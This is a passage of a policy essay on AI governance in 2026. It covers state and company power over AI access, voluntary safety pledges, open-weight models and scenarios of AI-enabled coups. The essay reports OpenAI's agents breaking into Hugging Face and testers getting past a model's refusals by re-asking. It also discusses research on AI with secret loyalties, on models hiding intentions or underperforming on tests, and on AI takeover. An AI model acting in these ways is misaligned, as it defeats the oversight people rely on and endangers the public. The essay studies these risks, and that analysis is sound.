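RUSI sees a greater danger in the government capturing AI companies than in the companies capturing the government. A company that gives the US government early access to its models gains an advantage in winning government contracts and protection against competitors. The benefits of being a trusted partner may outweigh the drawbacks of giving that access. OpenAI and Google stayed largely quiet during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and sought their own national security deals.

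Companies have no shared standard for how much access to give, so each negotiates alone. A company that has just been officially designated a supply chain risk has little power to refuse the next request. RUSI argues that a common, published standard would give companies more political weight to resist the pressure, though it would not remove it.

A company's good intentions may not be enough to keep a limit on surveillance in its government contracts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two companies both want this limit. If both insist, the government accepts it and each company gains 4. If only one insists, it loses 2, while its rival wins all the work and gains 6. If both give in, they share the work without the limit and each gains 1. Each company does better by giving in, whether the other insists (6 instead of 4) or gives in (1 instead of a loss of 2), so both end up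 with 1 when they could have had 4.

Events in February 2026 looked much like the case in which only one company insists on limits, though OpenAI would say that it kept the important ones. A standard could change the outcome if every company followed it and the government could not easily replace them all. But rivals who agree to refuse a customer may break competition law, which is a reason for Congress or an outside body to write the standard.

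The ties could become closer. RUSI notes that Trump and other officials have favoured the government taking stakes in AI companies, as it did when it acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel. A government that owned part of Anthropic or OpenAI would gain financially whenever it approved one of that company's models, and would lose whenever a competitor took the company's customers. It would have the same conflict of interest that makes people distrust companies to judge their own products.

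Even when no shares are involved, private settlements leave outsiders little to examine. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiation ended both of the summer's restrictions, on Anthropic's models and on GPT-5.6. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than laws or ordinary agency rules.

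### The employees' letter

Some employees of AI companies want the government to help relieve the competitive pressure on their companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement on the automation of AI research. It warns that progress might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", but does not ask for a pause.

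The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the employees had support from company leaders. OpenAI responded that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic said that its research pointed to the need for tools to do so, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

They disagreed about what should follow. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan was better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge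 international coordination to pace automated research* collects these comments.

A shared slowdown could protect the leading companies' profits, so the request fits Stigler's account of industries asking the government to limit competition. But the signatories also reason, as in the example of the two companies, that slowing down alone only hands the lead to a rival. A company that sincerely wants to be careful would therefore need someone to restrain its competitors too. This makes the request weak evidence of either good or bad faith.

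### A "morally binding" promise

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls". Trump called it morally binding and praised its "tremendous self-policing aspect".

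In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, examined the pact's wording. Agreements that CFIUS makes with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the one-page pact, the companies wrote only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, so nobody could prove that a company had broken its commitment. The former official also saw nothing that changed the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing new abilities.

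Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute was more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calling the framework a positive step in many ways but noting that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The commitment also left room for later regulation, and companies that have publicly endorsed independent audits will find it harder to oppose a law requiring them.

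AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that supporters of mandatory rules think voluntary promises leave too much to the companies, especially as models do more work unsupervised and their reasoning becomes harder to understand. VandeHei and Allen observed that by early December there was still no new law or real enforcement. Anthropic's six-week delay had gone further than the commitment required, and Amodei argued in his November essay that only a law could make every company comply.

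Both sides still gained from the ceremony, because the president could show that he had acted and the companies accepted no duty that a court could enforce. The companies used the word "will" once, when they promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. If those standards later become law, the six companies will have written the rules that their smaller competitors must follow.

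## Would freely downloadable models spread power?

Open-weight models spread some of the power that gatekeepers hold, because nobody needs permission to run a model they have already downloaded. They help less when users can't afford the computers to run them, and they depend on companies continuing to release them.

### A way around a refusal

Hugging Face needed a model of this kind in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It first tried to analyse the records of the attack with frontier models, through their developers' services. The requests included large amounts of real attack code, and the developers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's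 *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A trusted-access programme might eventually have let the company in, but even the fastest tier of Anthropic's later programme aims to answer within two days, which is a long wait during a break-in.

A developer that publishes weights gives up its control over users but keeps the advantage of having seen the model first. Users get a model that nobody can change or retire. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that their security firm tests open models for this reason, because a closed model might fall under export controls or its developer might quietly weaken it for security work.

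Published models can also help people who stay with a closed one, because its developer knows they could leave. Customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used the leading American and Chinese companies' models about equally in May 2026. In June, their use of the American models rose by two-thirds and their use of the Chinese models tripled. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (2026) gives Washington's unpredictable decisions about access as one cause. The directive against Fable 5 came in June, but Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 that month, and Chinese models are cheap, so the directive may explain only a little of the change.

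### How good the substitute is

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, said it was clearly the strongest open model ever released. Only Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on a general index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Kimi K3's abilities were uneven. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* (2026), it ranked first for website code, ahead of Fable 5. But it solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of a mathematics test on which some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind the best closed models. He guessed the gap was six months, because Kimi K3 probably did better on tests than it would in ordinary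 use.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, calculated a shorter lag in December. He takes an open model's score on a fixed version of the Artificial Analysis index and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model, and by this measure it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

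The lag is about twice as long in cybersecurity. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The figures differ partly because they cover different abilities and tasks of different lengths. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short security exercises but nearly seven months behind when carrying out a long attack on a simulated network. AISI is less confident in the second figure because it comes from fewer tests.

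Another reason is that developers can train for public tests, intentionally or not. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Raschka's estimate of three months may therefore be too low. That estimate also leaves out closed models that the public can't use, so open models are further behind what trusted partners have.

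In November, the testing company Vals had AI models try to break into simulated company networks. A version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved customers met about 81% of the goals, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder of the two exercises, where the attacker had to go through one company to reach another. OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals there, and DeepSeek's met 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026).

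### What a few months' lag costs

For most office work, a customer refused access to closed models loses little by using open models that lag behind them. The research firm RedMonk thinks AI became good enough for serious use with the closed models of November 2025, and that open models reached that level between April and July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026).

Lacking the newest model does more harm to people who defend computer systems. Mediafax also quotes a summary of research on 13 large firms that got Claude Mythos Preview in April and later disclosed about 40% more software flaws than 26 other large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13, and they may have been better at finding flaws anyway, so the model probably accounts for only part of the difference. Still, a hospital that can't get the newest model may miss flaws that a better-connected hospital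 would have found.

Such a hospital also never catches up, because it gets each closed model's abilities a few months late, and by then the approved users have a newer model. If progress sped up, the same lag would leave it further behind.

### The "Open Weights" letter

Within a week of Kimi K3's launch, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were improperly training their models on the answers of American ones. It hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the practice "IP theft", according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity* (2026).

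On 24 July a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open models let universities and small firms build on advanced AI without training their own, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. If only a few closed models have the most advanced abilities, a failure or break-in at one company can affect everyone who relies on it. The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after publication and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions, and to act against unlawful copying without banning the common practice of training one model on another's answers.

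Meta, Palantir, IBM and the French developer Mistral signed the letter. Google and OpenAI added their names the next day, and by 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. Anthropic did not sign, although Amazon, one of its main investors, did.

Most of the signatories would gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever builds or runs them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers, and start-ups want cheaper AI. Anthropic would gain if there were no open models, because it has to charge enough to justify an enormous valuation. But it has also argued consistently that open models lack safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and biology, and its financial interest doesn't make that argument wrong.

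Five days before the letter, David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's signature is evidence against that charge in its own case, but signing required little of the company because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

### Barak's argument

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI and teaches at Harvard, gives a political reason for spreading AI widely in *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory. He points to the hobbyists of the 1970s, who wanted to take computing away from large institutions and whose movement led to the personal computer. They succeeded because computers became small and cheap. AI is instead moving into ever larger data centres, so Barak fears that power will by default end up with a few organisations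 or with the AI itself.

Barak doesn't think this is inevitable. More computing power makes AI more intelligent, but people and legislators still decide how much individual freedom to give up for efficiency and safety. He accepts that the dangers are real, but so were the Soviet spies of the McCarthy years and the terrorists at the time of the US National Security Agency surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. He argues that in both cases, in hindsight, the loss of liberty wasn't worth it.

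Barak also distrusts the idea that the right people must win first and share power afterwards, and compares it to revolutions that end in authoritarian rule. He writes that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and he applies this even to a well-behaved AI. He thinks the United States has lasted because of checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints.

This is a good argument against a single gatekeeper of any kind, but it supports publishing weights less directly, since several competing closed developers would also prevent a monopoly. Barak's historical examples also involve threats that a free society could survive. He would answer that governments should measure the dangers of AI instead of assuming the worst. That is sensible, but measuring them after the weights are published is too late to prevent the release.

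### Dangerous abilities spread too

People whom every developer would turn away can still use an open model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few requests from AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by asking again.

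In cybersecurity there is a reasonable answer, because defenders can use the same models and the lag gives them time to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, was premature in arguing in June that it was already too late to keep these abilities from attackers. Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 better than Anthropic's coding tool at detecting one common kind of flaw, but he told SC Media for *More Mythos-like models are coming* (2026) that no open model was close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM 5.3 came months later, and an open release of a model like Mythos in April would have taken that time away from defenders.

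The answer is much weaker for biology. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but nobody can protect people from a new disease that fast. RedMonk mentions the counterargument that making a biological weapon is far harder in practice than attacking software, which is probably the best reason to think the releases so far have been tolerable. That is less reassuring for future models, which may help with more of the practical steps. Since a developer can't undo publication, it would make sense to test a model for biological abilities before releasing it, even if the developer accepts the cyber risk.

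### Few people can run the largest models

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). A graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory would hold about a fiftieth of that. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, lists a setup with at least 64 specialised chips for running it. Mozilla's report says Kimi K3 is open but most people who have it can't run it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below.

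One answer is to rent access to the model from a company that hosts it. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies offered Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price. If one refuses a customer, the customer can try the other six. But the host can read the customer's requests, and renting isn't especially cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost per task at $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

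Small models are also improving quickly. In August Alibaba published a version of Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters, which can fit on a single good graphics card. Willison reported that it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters. That makes Mozilla's figure for a single chip look too pessimistic. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models for home computers were a year or less behind the best models. So a person with one machine can have good AI, but probably not good enough to match an attacker with a data centre.

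### Publication is a choice

A company that publishes its models' weights can later stop, or release new models under a stricter licence. Meta published its Llama models but has since turned to a closed one, Muse Spark. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Willison explained that a business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months now needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially. Moonshot can therefore turn away the larger hosts that people without the hardware to run K3 depend on.

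Governments can also restrict access to these models. Beijing's October draft would let it license the export of large models, and Washington has considered keeping Chinese models from American users. Closed developers may have some influence too. If Chinese companies rely on American models' answers for training, blocking their accounts would widen the lag. Mowshowitz thinks such training clearly helped Kimi K3, but according to Interconnects it contributed little at most.

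Existing copies would survive all of this, and developers outside China also publish models. By Raschka's method, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind the best closed models when Amazon released it. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing, the lag would grow from about three months to about six.

Some publishers also have lasting commercial reasons to keep releasing open models. RedMonk notes that Nvidia's open models help it sell chips, and that Google and Alibaba use theirs to attract cloud customers. Start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such business, so they may be the first to stop if money runs short.

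### An attack could bring harsher control

Suppose someone uses an open model to shut down a country's hospitals. The government would be under great pressure to act, but it couldn't withdraw the model. It might ban publication and search hosting companies, or inspect private computers for forbidden weights. Howard warned in 2023 that licensing would lead to this kind of surveillance, but a disaster caused by an unlicensed model could lead to it sooner. On this view, people who value freedom should accept modest checks now to avoid much harsher ones.

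Events in 2026 partly support this objection. The US government took Fable 5 offline over a technique that added little danger, and it hinted at a ban on Chinese models though no attack had taken place. Given how strongly it reacted in these cases, it probably would not show restraint after a major attack.

But keeping models closed doesn't remove the risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's closed models, and Hugging Face used an open model to investigate. A serious attack with a stolen or jailbroken closed model could lead to the same crackdown. Early licensing might not prevent a later panic either, since officials could treat a disaster as proof that the licensing rules had been too lenient. Nobody can say whether open release or early licensing is more likely to end in harsh control. The objection does give supporters of open models a selfish reason to test them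 carefully, because one bad release could discredit the rest.

### Public computing for researchers

As a middle course, governments could pay for computing power and models that researchers can use without a company's permission. The "Open Weights" letter calls for part of this, including more computing power for researchers and start-ups, and shared data and testing tools. Konwinski's proposed research commons would go further by doing frontier research itself.

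The cheapest kind of public computing centre would run models that others have already published. A university without the 64 specialised chips needed to run Kimi K3 could use the centre's. Researchers could then examine the model's inner workings and retrain it, which closed developers rarely allow. The centre would still depend on Moonshot, which develops Kimi, and a few other companies to keep publishing their models.

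A country that didn't want to depend on models released by others would have to train its own. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The largest released Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which would take 14 million chip-hours and cost $28 million. Current frontier models take about 50 times as many operations, which would cost about $1.4 billion. Failed experiments, data and salaries would add a great deal to both figures. Even so, a wealthy country could plausibly pay for a public model about as strong as the open Chinese ones, but staying at the frontier would mean spending billions of dollars repeatedly.

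Switzerland's public universities have shown that a more modest effort is possible. In September 2025 they released Apertus, an open model whose training data and methods are also public. It has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

A public centre would need funding for several years at a time, because any model it trained would soon fall behind. It would have to pay engineers enough to keep them from leaving for Anthropic or OpenAI. It would also need a secure supply of chips, which several signatories of the letter sell or rent. It should publish its criteria and explain its refusals. If there were two or three centres with separate committees, a researcher rejected by one could apply to another.

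Each centre would then have to decide whether to publish the weights of the models it trains. If it does, a researcher it has turned away can run the same models on computers rented elsewhere. If a model turns out to have dangerous biological abilities, the centre might keep the weights on its own machines and require researchers to get its approval to work with them there.

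## Could control over access lead to a seizure of power?

Controlling access to the AI models of 2026 would not be enough to seize a country. Some researchers fear that control over much stronger AI would be enough, and a few of the conditions they describe already exist. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours ranks this risk among the world's most pressing problems, though it is very unsure how large the risk is and what would solve it.

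Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the argument in detail. The paper concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can control robots that replace soldiers. No such AI currently exists.

### Why rulers need other people

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by a small group. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In a military coup, part of the army takes over. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office gradually strips courts and lawmakers of the power to object, as happened in Venezuela.

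Even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and all of these people can refuse. In AXRP's August 2025 interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with its rule.

However, plotters can succeed without the support of most of the army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who dislike the coup go along with it, because each expects the others to. Established democracies rarely have military coups because their soldiers are loyal to the law and expect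 other soldiers to be loyal too.

### How AI could replace them

A robot soldier would have whatever loyalty its makers gave it. Forethought's report describes a scenario in which a government rushes to deploy robot soldiers because a rival power is doing the same. The president insists that troops must obey their commander-in-chief, and nobody settles what a robot should do when an order is illegal. These robots would obey an order to close down a parliament, which human soldiers might refuse.

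An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. If AI does most of a company's research, the chief executive could tell it to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to later models and eventually to the military systems they help design. Outside auditors might miss it if their own AI was much weaker than the company's. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, but in 2025 Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover.

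AI could replace civilian workers on a huge scale. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run one to ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, about five times as long as a full-time employee, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people, more than the whole human workforce. The estimate assumes a system that nobody has built, as even the best models of November 2026 fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

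If AI did reach that standard, protests and strikes would lose much of their force. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped bring back their dismissed chief executive by threatening to leave. That threat would have had little effect if AI could have done their jobs. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would also have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as sometimes happens in countries that depend on oil revenue.

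### How access could narrow

If everyone had equally good AI, people could use it to stop each other from seizing power. Forethought therefore worries most about a future in which very few people can use the best systems. It expects the number of leading projects to fall, and fewer people inside each project to have access to its strongest models.

The AI industry is already concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value. Rising costs are one reason to expect fewer AI projects. A government might also merge projects for security, or AI might become so good at AI research that the first company to automate it pulls far ahead of the others.

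Many employees at AI companies can now use models with few safeguards because they need them for their work. Once AI does the research, the companies will no longer have that reason to give so many people access. Senior leaders could then secretly develop stronger models, and could even instruct a model loyal to them to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

Safety restrictions can narrow access further, even when each one is sensible. Suppose a model can design a new weapon. Its developer keeps the model from the public, then from most employees, since any of them might leak it. But the chief executive may demand unrestricted and unmonitored use to save time, and the head of state may demand it for national security. Few people in the company or the government can refuse them, so the restrictions would bind everyone except the people best placed to seize power.

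Security concerns can reduce the number of insiders who know what an AI model can do. In 2026, the National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to confine their cryptography research to a small team, and the government's August framework reportedly limits employees' use of a model during its review. Both steps may have been justified, and neither is known to have left a single person in control.

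| Step in the argument | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rulers need soldiers, officials and workers | Observed throughout history |
| A few companies build the strongest AI | Observed |
| Developers use new models before the public can | Observed |
| Developers restrict dangerous abilities for safety | Observed |
| AI speeds up AI research | Observed, but modest so far: about 1.9 times at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |
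| One project pulls far ahead of the others | Forecast |
| Only a few leaders can use the best models | Forecast |
| AI replaces most soldiers and officials | Forecast |
| AI has secret loyalties that competent auditors can't find | Forecast |

The observed steps are not enough for a coup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it would fail. Forethought's explanation relies on the forecasts in the last four rows. Not all of them have to come true for a coup to happen, since a president with an obedient robot army would not need secret loyalties or better AI than everyone else.

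### Could a company do it?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) compares AI to cars, which the police need because criminals have them. Software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them. Armies may eventually need AI to defend against other armies' AI. If one company's models became far better than everyone else's (Cotra's example is Claude), only those models could defend people against them.

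The leading companies were within a few months of each other when Cotra wrote in June 2026. But if AI made AI research progress ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth as much as a 30-month lead is now. The leading company could then sell the government an AI system that was secretly loyal to the company, or keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

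One way to prevent a seizure of power would be to keep several companies equally advanced. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and notes that a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe. Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would check that companies complied.

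The rule about internal models conflicts with the reason for restricting dangerous ones. It would have required Anthropic to either sell Mythos Preview to anyone in April or stop using it. Forethought prefers to give dangerous abilities to several trusted groups, such as auditors and both the executive and legislative branches of government. This would prevent one company from being the only user without making the abilities available to criminals.

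A company would also face obstacles that Cotra's short essay doesn't discuss. In the AXRP interview, Davidson points out that someone might invent a better test for secret loyalties five years later, try it on a stored copy of the model and expose the plot. The company would also have to keep control of hundreds of different military systems, many designed by other contractors and checked by people who are already looking for Chinese sabotage. Davidson thinks this might be impossible.

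The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested another reason for hope. A company that can give its AI a hidden goal should worry that the AI already has a hidden goal of its own, in which case helping it gain power would be disastrous for the company too. Davidson replied that the company might have good tests for this, and that companies may spread their AI widely despite the risk. But he agreed that a plotter would need to get its AI into the army faster than its rivals, so a real fear of losing control would make the plan less attractive.

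The state is the largest obstacle to a company seizing power. In June 2026 Anthropic had one of the best models in the world and took it offline within hours of receiving a government letter. A company with vastly better AI might behave differently, but the government would probably notice its growing power and step in before it got that far. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, similarly argued that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that nationalisation would also risk concentrating power.

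### Could a head of state do it?

A president commands the army but by default would have to get the best AI models from a company. However, a president could do much of the work of seizing power openly. If the law lets military robots obey the president, there is no need to build secret loyalties into them. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army, but isn't confident that its wording would forbid an army of robots that answered to the president alone.

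Even without robots, a government could use AI to watch many more people and to enforce old laws selectively against its opponents. It could use AI to replace officials who might refuse an order or report it. A ruling party with the only first-class AI adviser could get better help than the opposition with writing propaganda and finding legal loopholes.

Forethought hoped that contracts between AI companies and governments would provide some protection, because a government can't change a contract by itself. However, a government can still switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

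Davidson sees arguments on both sides about whether a company or a president is more likely to seize power. A company has its models from the start, while a president already has political authority and can act openly. The events of 2026 make a seizure by the president look easier, at least in the United States, because the government could take a model off the market and companies complied with mere requests. But a US president still depends on judges, lawmakers and soldiers who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson is more worried about countries such as China and Russia, where a leader has already removed many of those checks.

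### One project instead of several

A government could greatly narrow access by merging its country's AI companies into a single project. A US congressional commission has called for a project like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any intellectual work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, considers what merging the companies would change.

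If there were only one project, no Western rival could examine its claims and expose misconduct. Governments and auditors would struggle to find a secret loyalty, because nobody outside the project would understand the technology as well as the people inside it.

With a single AI project, everyone outside it would also have worse AI. Competing companies sell their best products quickly and cheaply so they don't lose customers, but a project without competitors could keep its strongest models for itself.

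A single project would also have closer ties to the government, because a president has limited time to spend on AI and can supervise one project more closely than five. Closer supervision would make the project less independent of the president, even though it might sound like better oversight.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising AI development in a single project is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, though they stress how unsure they are. Good rules could reduce the danger, for example by having the project train the models and let many companies adapt and sell them. But the project's leaders could reverse that policy, whereas competing companies have to offer access to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring its own rules once it became powerful.

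They also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. High costs favour fewer projects, but two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it. A government could also limit the leader's advantage by making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. This would spread power among companies, but each sale would create another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

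### The case for a single project

Companies that fear losing to a competitor have a reason to skimp on safety. A single Western project would have no Western competitor, and by combining the companies' chips it might get far enough ahead of China to slow down at a dangerous moment. Hadshar and Davidson accept that this is possible, but they think China would probably speed up in response and try harder to steal the model weights. They also think regulation could reduce the race between Western companies without a merger.

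The hope for regulation looks weaker two years later, because Congress had not passed a law on the pace of frontier development by December 2026. If Congress continues not to act, having several competing companies will be more dangerous than Hadshar and Davidson assumed.

Security is another argument for merging. A government could protect a single project as it protects its military secrets, whereas if several companies have frontier models, a thief can target the one with the weakest defences. One critic of the analysis illustrated this online with invented numbers. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three companies, the thief has to divide the effort, and the chance of success against each falls to one in three. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

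In this example, three companies would be as safe as one project only if the thief's chance of success against each fell to about one in five. Government help with security might achieve that. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a single project would also be a more tempting target, because China would infer from its existence that the United States considered AGI decisive.

Other comments concerned the danger that people lose control of AI altogether. One critic argued that every project that builds AGI risks producing a system that turns against people, and that a single failure might be impossible to undo. If each project had an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure among three projects would be about 14%. The critic therefore wanted a few carefully controlled attempts.

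Davidson replied that one responsible company could also rescue the others, by finding a safety method and sharing it or by proving that the usual training methods are dangerous. The critic doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to their competitors. Davidson accepted that the balance might change once AI could design weapons that could destroy the world, since a good company might then be unable to repair the damage a bad one did.

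This disagreement depends on whether good AI can contain bad AI. The break-in at Hugging Face gives Davidson's side some support, because Hugging Face used another developer's model to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done. But the attack was limited, and Hugging Face was still able to investigate it. The 14% figure may also be too high, since Cotra expects companies to train their AI in similar ways. If they all make the same mistake, three projects are not much more dangerous than one, but each project is also less likely to be able to contain another's AI.

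Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10% and acknowledge that many people think it is higher. Someone who puts the chance at 50% could accept their whole analysis of power and still prefer a single project. In the AXRP interview, Davidson ranked coups second to an AI takeover in importance, but thought extra work on coups would do more good because so few people were studying them.

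Another critic thought narrower access hardly mattered, because people could wait a few years for AI abilities to spread. Hadshar and Davidson's side answered that even a short period of very unequal power makes permanent dictatorship more likely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives some support to both positions. It warns that people with secret access to frontier systems could threaten existing institutions, but adds that the spread of AI abilities could help preserve checks on power. The risk depends on whether those abilities would spread before anyone could use the advantage.

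### A project shared by several governments

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that, if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI may gain enough of an advantage to disarm every army and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then be a world government in practice, whether or not it had planned to be. A company is the least likely kind of project to reach this position, because its own government could take it over first.

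Anyone who takes the possibility of a seizure of power seriously has more reason to want a government-led project from the start. Company boards were not designed to exercise political power, and a hurried nationalisation during a crisis would probably leave other countries out. If several democratic governments shared control, the rest could resist any one that became authoritarian.

Forethought proposes giving each member country a fixed share of the votes. If votes were allocated by population, a country might gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. The arrangement would be temporary, with a set date for renegotiation. Countries outside the project would share its benefits so that they had less reason to attack it.

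This conflicts less than it seems to with Hadshar and Davidson's preference for several projects. They ask whether a government should merge its companies, while the later paper is about who should be in charge if one project is going to win anyway. Its conclusions are also tentative and cover only what this one scenario makes more desirable, leaving out other considerations.

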